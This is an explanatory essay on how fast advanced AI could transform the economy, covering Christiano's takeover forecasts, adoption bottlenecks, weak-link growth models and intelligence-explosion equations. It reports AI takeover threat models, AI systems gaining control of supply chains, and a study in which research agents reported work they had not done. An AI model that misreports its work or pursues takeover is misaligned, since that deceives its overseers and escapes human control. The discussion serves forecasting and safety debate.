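The test is whether world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. Neither has happened yet, so strictly, nobody can say what the result will be. Growth is still ordinary, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. In the table, growth is still below 4% when AI is nearly 1% of the economy, four years before growth reaches 37%.

Events so far count more against Christiano's reasoning than against his test. He expected that shortly before AI could transform everything, it would already be transforming a great deal. By late 2026 an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, which almost no living mathematician could do, but the typical office had not changed to a comparable degree.

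One way to defend him is to deny that these systems are nearly transformative. Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that people who think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work have a naive idea of what automating a job means. He has argued for a year and a half that models lack some of the learning abilities a worker needs, and that this limits their productivity. A model may prove theorems better than a professor and still be a poor replacement for an office manager, because it doesn't learn the job while doing it.

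If that is the explanation, the gap is smaller than the mathematics suggests, and output is low because the systems are less useful than they look. But this creates a different problem for Christiano, because if one missing ability holds back thousands of jobs, adding it could make them all automatable at about the same time. He could reply that the first models to learn on the job will do it badly, and that companies will use them anyway. The pace of economic change would then depend on how long models remain bad at it.

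### What Christiano said in November 2026

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center, which researches how to make AI do what people intend, and he recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He thought most of the risk lay more than a year away, but also saw "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months".

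In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the following week, he spoke as a private citizen and said he thought there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if nobody slows down. By superintelligence he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. His immediate worry was that companies are automating AI development, which could quickly increase both the amount and the quality of the work going into it.

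Christiano's timeline is much shorter than in an earlier interview with Patel, when he gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The two interviews didn't use exactly the same milestone, but that can't plausibly explain the change from 15% by 2030 to a third within a year. He told his Toronto audience that the trajectory of the previous three to six months had been "extremely alarming" to people following it closely.

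Much else in Christiano's view is the same. In 2018 he already thought an intelligence explosion very likely and gave a fast takeoff a substantial chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016.

The old prediction about the economy, however, is hard to reconcile with superintelligence by November 2027. Suppose world output grew by 3% a year from late 2023 to late 2026, or about 9% in total. To complete a four-year doubling by late 2027, it would have to grow by another 83% in a single year, which is nearly a one-year doubling. So in the third of cases where superintelligence comes that soon, it would almost certainly come before the four-year doubling.

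Takeoff could count as slow by Christiano's definition even if superhuman AI arrived in a world that looked much like today's. If a superintelligence existed in 2027 but factories and robots took years to build, output might then double over four years and only later double in one.

He also no longer describes AI as having to spread through the economy before it becomes superhuman. In the interview, he explains why a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with. A company could build such a system without first selling a slightly worse one. Christiano's 2018 argument that a slightly worse system comes first would still hold, but only the company's own staff might see it.

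## The view that adoption, not capability, sets the pace

Christiano's 2018 argument assumed that people would start using each improvement in AI fairly soon after it was developed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think adoption is the slow part. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would transform the economy and society over decades.

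"Normal" is a slightly misleading word for what this view's proponents expect, because their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that they expect gradual effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. They do reject a fast takeoff, and they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

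### Four stages between a method and ordinary life

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change. The table follows Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference talk on *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How people measure it | What limits its speed |
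|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | Final details, reliability |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisational change, laws and norms |

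New methods need new ideas, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers may be worse than other scientists at finding fresh approaches.

Products take time to develop because a model can do well on a test without being much use on the job. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a general problem, since the tasks that are easiest to measure tend to be the least like professional work.

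Use grows slowly at first because people have to find out what a product is good for. A company can now release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant release has probably made the whole process slightly faster, because it removes one of many delays.

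Adaptation is the least predictable stage, because it often requires many parties to agree. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it. Competition can also use up the gains from AI. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write, they may just write more.

### Capability and reliability

A system is capable of a task if it can do the task, and reliable if it does so nearly every time. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference the capability-reliability gap. They think it has been a major barrier to useful AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

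A small error rate matters a lot in a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it will complete a 20-step task correctly only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time. An agent that succeeds 36% of the time can give an impressive demonstration, but no company would trust it to run payroll. A modest improvement per step can therefore make such an agent useful, so this particular limit could disappear quickly.

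Some failures only turn up in use. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI can learn many abilities only through real-world use. Narayanan says in his slides that "learning from the internet is over" and that AI now has to learn by doing. Much company knowledge is secret or unwritten, so developers can't train a model on it. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, and societies won't let AI developers expand those experiments as fast as the developers want. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars had to learn on real roads.

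If most abilities are like driving, each generation of AI can come only after people have used the last one. Slow adoption would then slow the frontier too, and no laboratory could suddenly make the gap much wider.

Mathematics is a clear exception. AI improved rapidly there without first working in a mathematics department, because a computer can check a proof. So the argument depends on how many other valuable abilities AI can learn in the laboratory alone.

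### What changed in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously, and they think too few people do both. In their account, many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics see only the potential, while people who want to protect existing professions and institutions often see only the obstacles.

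They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. Their view of recursive self-improvement has changed more. The 2025 essay barely discussed it, and the guide said AI researchers were nowhere close to it. Measuring progress towards it is now the first item on their research agenda, although they still disagree with the model of progress behind most forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

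They base much of their doubt on what they call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. To test open-ended research, Kapoor's team took the questions behind two human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of computing credit to write its own paper on each question. The original authors scored one of the AI's papers two out of six and the other one out of six. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese account of the test from the publisher of *Nature*, the system ran hundreds of experiments and handled the engineering well. But it settled on hypotheses too early, didn't go back when a method failed and left much of its time and computing power unused.

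Other researchers found similar weaknesses. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested nine agents on unpublished research directions from scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work that the agent hadn't done or numbers that contradicted its records.

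These results are good evidence of a chasm but weaker evidence that it is growing, because each comes from a single point in time. Measuring a trend would require giving the same open-ended tests to older and newer models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. Anthropic has already released stronger models than Opus 4.8.

Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Programmers can usually test whether code works, so something else must have made those tasks difficult for the agents.

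### Weak links

A superhuman AI could also have little effect on a workplace that has fully adopted it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet we aren't 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide what to calculate. When tasks complement each other in this way, the ones that nobody has automated limit total output.

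Suppose a lawyer spends 10 hours on each case, nine of them preparing documents and one talking to the client. If AI makes the preparation instant, a case takes one hour and the lawyer can handle 10 times as many. That is the limit unless AI also takes over the conversation. If AI makes preparation 100 times faster, a case takes 1.09 hours and the lawyer can handle 9.2 times as many. Making preparation instant would then add only 9% more cases.

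Even the tenfold gain depends on finding ten times as many clients. If the local court can't hear more cases, the lawyer has a lot more free time but finishes the same number of cases as before.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output then multiplies by

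(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, an unlimited amount of one task is enough to make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and the table adds 0.5 for comparison.

| Share of costs automated | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 |
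|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| One third (half of what labour earns) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |

Jones and Tonetti use the one-third case to represent AI that automates all cognitive work. The assumption that nothing else changes is a strong one here, because the people AI replaced could do other jobs. If they all moved to the remaining work and did it equally well, they would double the labour there, and output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%, which is still far from an explosion.

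Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens when automation produces new ideas, which allow more automation. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In their fastest scenario, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer sector. Jones's slides on *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) put growth at 13% in 2040, enough to double output in under six years. Growth explodes before 2060 in this scenario, unless people have to keep doing some essential tasks.

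These dates are much less reliable than the basic argument. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a method they call "heroic". They then calculated that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1 percentage points.

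The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mostly because its author expects automation to come sooner. The weak-link formula can't settle that disagreement because it gives the effect of automating a given share of tasks, but not when AI and robots will be able to do the last remaining tasks.

Those last tasks can be hard to identify. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the work radiologists do besides reading scans. Narayanan isn't sure the reason is that radiologists are better than AI at something, because nobody seems to have identified what that is. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, a better model might not be enough to automate it.

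### Can AI get round the limits?

*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay from the blog Second Thoughts, raises the possibility that AI will do the adapting itself. With earlier technologies, people had to rearrange their work to suit the machine. A more flexible AI could read a company's files, watch how its staff work and ask about whatever nobody had written down. This could greatly shorten the product and early-use stages. It would help less with the last stage, because an AI can design a better air traffic control system but can't make airlines, unions and governments agree to install it. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide makes the more general point that many limits lie outside the AI, so improving its design doesn't remove them.

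New firms might also replace old ones before the old ones adapt. *Lab vs. Life* mentions nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. A new accounting firm that uses AI from its first day has nobody to retrain, and its older rivals have to catch up or lose customers. But a start-up can't easily replace a hospital, a court or a power grid, and in risky fields it needs a record of reliable work before people will trust it. This reply therefore holds only for some industries, and the adoption lag would differ widely between industries.

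The reply that holds up best is that AI research needs little outside deployment. As Yudkowsky argued, a laboratory can use a new model in its own research without waiting for a regulator. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmark evidence, but the estimate still counts against the idea that frontier progress has to wait for ordinary users.

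Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even an AI that improved itself would face the same outside obstacles, though they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds. Their argument supports the claim that adoption would be slow, but not that the frontier would be. If laboratories speed up and everyone else doesn't, the gap widens. Suppose the adoption lag is 20 years and the frontier advances at 10 times its old pace for two years. By the formulas in the first section, the gap grows from 20 years of progress to 38 and takes 22 years to return to normal.

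Proponents of this view warn against combining it with that of *AI 2027*, because the two rest on different ideas of how technology affects the world. But AI could advance quickly in laboratories while hospitals adopt it slowly. A slow start also doesn't show that adoption will stay slow. The critical essay *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

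### A long gap that people can shorten

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, ordinary life could remain far behind the frontier for decades. They think people can change that gap. In their view, AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, so governments, companies and professions have many chances to influence what happens.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find new drugs quickly, while clinical trials still take years. They ask whether trials could be made faster, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations or by reforming the regulators. Narayanan also recommends investing in things that become more valuable as automation spreads, such as workforce training, digitised records and energy supply. These measures would shorten the adoption lag and so narrow the gap between frontier AI and ordinary life.

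This view explains benefits better than harms. Jones argues that weak links delay the gains from AI but may bring the dangers forward, because an attacker only has to break one link. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system without first retraining staff or waiting for a regulator. Kapoor and colleagues want to make resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from such shocks, central to managing AI's risks. But banks and hospitals would have to build much of that resilience themselves, and they may adopt new defences as slowly as they adopt other technology.

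## The view that research races ahead while the physical world lags

Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow mainly because people and organisations take time to adapt, but the physical world could also slow it. An AI in a data centre might do as much thinking as millions of scientists, but somebody still has to run the experiments, build the factories and supply the power. Of the four views, this one most directly predicts a gap between frontier AI and ordinary life that is both wide and long.

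People who aren't especially worried about AI often hold some version of this view. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many of them now expect AGI very soon but think the world will take a very long time to change. If so, their main disagreement with people who fear AI is now about what happens after AGI arrives, rather than when it arrives.

Part of the disagreement is about what AGI means. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster now at METR, told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a conference panel in New York. Seven out of ten panelists thought AI that could do "everything humans can do" was more likely than not by 2030, yet eight out of ten thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra pressed them, some replied that AGI more or less existed already. Someone who sets the bar for AGI that low will expect a long wait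 between AGI and superintelligence.

### Years of progress in physical technology

To avoid the trouble with definitions, Cotra proposes measuring progress in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft against their average pace over the past 20 years. The question is then how many years of progress, at that pace, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI became able in 2028 to do all their intellectual work.

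On the fast view, AI spends months improving its own software until it is vastly superhuman. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, but afterwards the AI needs only months, weeks or even days to produce inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the view Cotra calls slow, AI can't improve that quickly until machines also run the chip factories, mines and power plants it depends on, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, and think AI will make research modestly faster or merely stop it from slowing down.

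Cotra told 80,000 Hours that many people expect about 25 years' worth of change by 2050, while she sees a good chance of something like 10,000 years' worth. Her figure averages 400 years of progress per calendar year over 25 years, compared with one year of progress per calendar year in the more common view.

The gap between frontier AI and ordinary life can be both wide and long only if software improves quickly by itself and the physical world then takes years to follow. This scenario combines parts of the fast and slow takeoffs. Neither takeoff alone produces such a gap, because in the fast one the physical world catches up almost at once, and in the slow one physical automation begins before AI has pulled far ahead.

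Cotra herself expects research to move first and the physical world to follow after a fairly short delay. In another essay on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she guesses that AI will stop needing human AI researchers before it can run its own supply of chips and power. She told 80,000 Hours that AI could start to control that whole supply chain within a year or two of beating the top experts at all remote work. She also expects weaker AI to have changed the world a good deal by then.

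### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first people would have walked on the moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission 200 days before the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

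AI doesn't make people think, sleep or hold meetings any faster, so this would not have been the same history at a higher speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second version, in which the century takes its usual hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the missile negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been different and much riskier.

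The lag affects institutions as well as goods that nobody has built yet. Courts, parliaments and regulators would have to make many more decisions per year in the same number of hours.

### Three explosions

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration to come in three overlapping stages, each with its own limits.

| Stage | What grows | What limits it | How fast they think it could go |
|---|---|---|---|
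| Intelligence explosion | AI's total research effort | Power, chips, data and the scope for better algorithms | 5 to 25 times as much effort each year, for a decade after AI matches human researchers |
| Technology explosion | Discoveries and inventions | Experiments, equipment and human trials | A century of progress in under ten years |
| Industrial explosion | Factories, robots and power plants | Construction, robots, energy and permits | Output doubling every few years or months, and perhaps faster at its peak |

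For the second stage they borrow a formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β at 2.4, because new ideas get harder to find. With these values, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold, or to double roughly every year. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold.

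That margin comes from counting only thinking. In a footnote, they treat thinking as 70% of what goes into research, and equipment and physical work as the other 30%. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, the same method puts the required increase in thinking at over 7,000 times instead of 600, still far less than ten million.

But the footnote assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If the two are instead as hard to substitute for each other as the tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links, where σ is 0.3, unlimited thinking with the same laboratories would make technology advance only about 1.5 times as fast. Even at a σ of 0.5, it would advance only about 2.5 times as fast. Nobody knows which figure fits research, and the answer is surely different for mathematics and medicine. Society would also build more laboratories, but this view is about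 the delay while it does so.

Under a harsher assumption, that many experiments must be done one after another, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that ten million times the research effort would make progress about 13 times as fast as today. They admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear, especially as ideas get harder to find. They still think it more likely than not, though possibly after a lag of a few years.

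One of their reasons is that fast fields can make up for slow ones in the average. If mathematics, computer science and computational biology move fast enough, the world could make a century of progress overall with none in medicine. This may be true of technology as a whole, but it wouldn't help patients. A century of progress concentrated in fields that need no laboratory would widen the gap between research and the physical world and leave much of daily life unchanged.

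The industrial explosion would change daily life more visibly than the other stages. Today, more machines are of limited use without more people to operate them, but robots could build more robots. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, automated factories that could copy themselves in two years, and spent three quarters of their capacity doing so, would double in number about every two and a half years.

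Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast the whole economy could grow if machines did all the work. He calculated that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time. Growth would be this fast mainly because people now consume about four fifths of what they produce, whereas an automated economy could put far more into growth. If an automated economy reinvested only half its output, that output would double every 20 months.

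Those speeds apply to an economy that is already automated, and growth is slower on the way there. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AGI arrives. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Robot production would have to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI puts current output of robotic arms at about 570,000 a year and describes their growth as steady but slow.

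Some things might even become harder to get in the early years. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheap. For example, a family could use AI on their phone to design a house better than any human architect could, but be unable to find a builder.

Energy limits would probably slow the explosion but not stop it. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sunlight falling on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much energy as people use now. But building the solar farms would take time, perhaps about four years for the early stages, going by Binder's figure for a first doubling.

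Permits could add further delay. Binder argues, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse, that rules can't hold everywhere, because a country that waived them would soon outproduce the rest. This seems plausible for the world's total output, but it applies much less to a country that keeps its rules. The gap there could last for many more years unless the country imports the new goods.

### Can intelligence get round physical limits?

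In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a very intelligent AI may likewise need something other than intelligence. It might lack data or have to wait for cells to grow. Laws may forbid the quickest method, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and AI cannot break the laws of physics. Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but thinks it would gradually find ways past many of them, such as a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment.

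For biology, he guesses 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, roughly the same tenfold speed-up as MacAskill and Moorhouse's. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments and new equipment need a certain number of rounds of trial and error.

Amodei argues that scientific talent is scarcer than experiments. A small number of people, often the same ones repeatedly, make most of the big discoveries in biology, and many of those discoveries could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This argument resembles Patel's about the transformer and has the same weakness, because in hindsight we overlook the other leads that would have gone nowhere.

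Simulation could remove some of the waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could often replace physical experiments in fields such as materials science and robotics. They point to AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. But they note that a predicted structure doesn't fully reveal what a protein does in the body.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI has to learn most tasks in the real world rather than in simulation, which would keep the gap narrower. Often the necessary data doesn't exist until somebody tries the task, so learning more from each example doesn't help. An isolated AI would also struggle to tell whether it was improving or just getting better at its own tests. The argument is convincing for tasks that depend on how people will react, such as selling a product or winning an election.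 It is weaker for molecules and metals, because they follow known physical laws, even where the calculations are hard.

Where experiments can't be avoided, AI could plan them better. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI doing the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choose the most useful experiments and analyse the results. AI could also have people run many experiments at once. That would reduce the number of rounds, but each round would still take as long as the processes in the cells or metals being studied.

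AI could also rely on people for physical work while robots remain scarce. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could maintain and expand itself without any human help. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20. He recalls visiting a company whose sidewalk delivery robots worked well. He expected to see them everywhere, but six years later he still didn't. He also doubts that humanoid robots will soon be durable and cheap enough to repair.

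Yet Lee accepts that an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, so the AI would not be self-sufficient, but it could still change ordinary life because those people already exist. Binder adds that if people had to do one task in every 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Closing the gap is therefore much easier than making AI self-sufficient. But it requires willing workers with the right skills in the right places. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks left behind.

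### Designing a drug and testing it

Drugs are a good test of this dispute because AI could do most of the design on computers, but most of a trial is spent waiting for results. According to Amodei, experiments on people often take years, and studies of long-term effects can take decades. The mRNA vaccines against COVID were approved much faster, in nine months.

Paperwork took up some of those nine months. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. Holding the meeting immediately would have shortened the nine months by about a tenth. Amodei thinks approval should arguably have taken about two months in all, which would have required much bigger changes.

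He assumes that a future drug will take a few attempts of about a year each. If a disease takes three attempts, one after another, the cure takes three years to reach patients, even if AI designs each version in an afternoon. By then the successful version is a year old. If biology is meanwhile advancing at ten times its old pace, those patients get a medicine that is 10 years of progress, at the old pace, behind what laboratories can then design.

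Better drugs would be easier to test. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, because researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with ten times the benefit needs about a hundredth as many. A company can recruit this smaller group far sooner, but it still has to wait for the benefit to appear.

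The wait for trial results was short for the COVID vaccines, because the virus was spreading so fast that many volunteers were soon exposed to it. A drug against ageing would take much longer to test, since people age over decades. Amodei proposes finding a biological marker that shows early on whether ageing has slowed. AI might well find a promising one quickly, but researchers would need to know that changing the marker makes people live longer. Unless they could establish this from existing records, they would have to follow people for decades.

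## Whether AI research can feed on itself

An AI company can test most ideas for better software on its own computers, whereas a drug trial has to wait for patients to recover. If AI does that research, each improvement gives the company more or better researchers for the next round. The result could be a software intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress from better algorithms, data and code, without more chips. All of it could happen inside data centres, so it would widen the gap between frontier AI and ordinary life faster than progress that has to wait for new factories.

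A loop like this doesn't necessarily speed up progress, because each improvement uses up an idea and the ideas that remain may be harder to find. Progress speeds up only if AI's research labour grows fast enough to outweigh the extra difficulty.

### The standard model

Most researchers who study the loop start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones, the economist behind the weak-link argument, published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* halves the computing power a given result takes. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. Efficiency then improves at the rate

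d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where δ is a constant. As in MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0.5, they go only 41% faster. The effect of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate *g*:

*g* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

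With a fixed team of people, the growth rate *g* falls as the software improves. If β is 2/3, for example, an eightfold rise in efficiency cuts *g* to a quarter of its earlier value. A company has to keep hiring to keep *g* steady.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is a fixed stock of computing power. Substituting this gives

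d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

*g* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

Better software now raises growth by adding labour and lowers it by leaving harder problems. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows, and if they are equal, growth stays constant.

People usually write the condition for acceleration as *r* = λ/β > 1 and call *r* the returns to research effort. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the same letter for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both definitions put the threshold at 1 but give different values. If λ is 1 and β is 2/3, *r* is 1.5 by the usual definition and 1.33 by Ord's. The published estimates are of the ratio λ/β.

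MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for technology as a whole give an *r* of only about 0.3. Runaway progress in AI software would require unusually high returns to research in that field.

### How long the acceleration takes

Since *g* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), it grows by λ − β per cent whenever efficiency grows by 1%. It follows that 1/*g* falls by λ − β every year. The pace reaches ten times its starting value, *g*₀, when 1/*g* has fallen by 90%, which takes

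years to a tenfold pace = 0.9 / ((λ − β) × *g*₀)

If λ = 1, β = 2/3, and efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research, then *g*₀ is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. The pace reaches ten times its starting value after 0.9 / (1/3 × 1.1), or about 2.5 years.

By that time the software is 1,000 times as efficient, an advance that would have taken 6.3 years at the old pace. The average pace over the period is well below tenfold because most of the acceleration comes near the end. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the research organisation Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing power. On that assumption, and with no new chips, 6.3 years of software progress amounts to about three years of overall AI progress, so after two and a half years the frontier would be about eight months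 ahead of its old trend.

The pace would then rise another tenfold within three months, during which the frontier would gain another three years of progress. Anyone judging by the size of the gap would notice little until shortly before it became wide.

### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* from the history of computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding success. It compares how fast software in each field became more efficient with how fast the number of research papers grew, using papers as a stand-in for researchers. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models have the highest, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields both include values below 1, and one goes down to 0.38.

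Paper counts are a crude measure. Counting only papers on language misses some of the work behind language models. For example, these models rely on residual connections, which pass information past some layers of a network and came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only one average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

A second measure uses data from OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. Each year, its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while the software efficiency of language models tripled. If computing gets two thirds of the weight, *r* is about 0.96, just below the threshold. The true *r* may be higher, because this measure leaves out the academic research that OpenAI drew on, which probably grew more slowly.

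The most prominent recent assessment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They give another reason why estimates of *r* could be too high. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some methods, including the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Some apparent gains from software may have depended on more chips. But most estimates also ignore improvements that companies make after a model's main training, which would make the estimates too low.

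Chan and colleagues nevertheless used Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate that progress would be ten times as fast about 1.5 years after full automation, if *r* stayed the same and no other bottleneck appeared. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Their estimate is shorter than the 2.5 years in the worked example mostly because they assume a faster start. Efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months, which is more than a sixfold gain per year instead of a threefold one. That alone cuts the time to just under 1.5 years. They also average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The gap between λ and β is then 0.39 instead of 0.33, which cuts the time further, to about 15 months.

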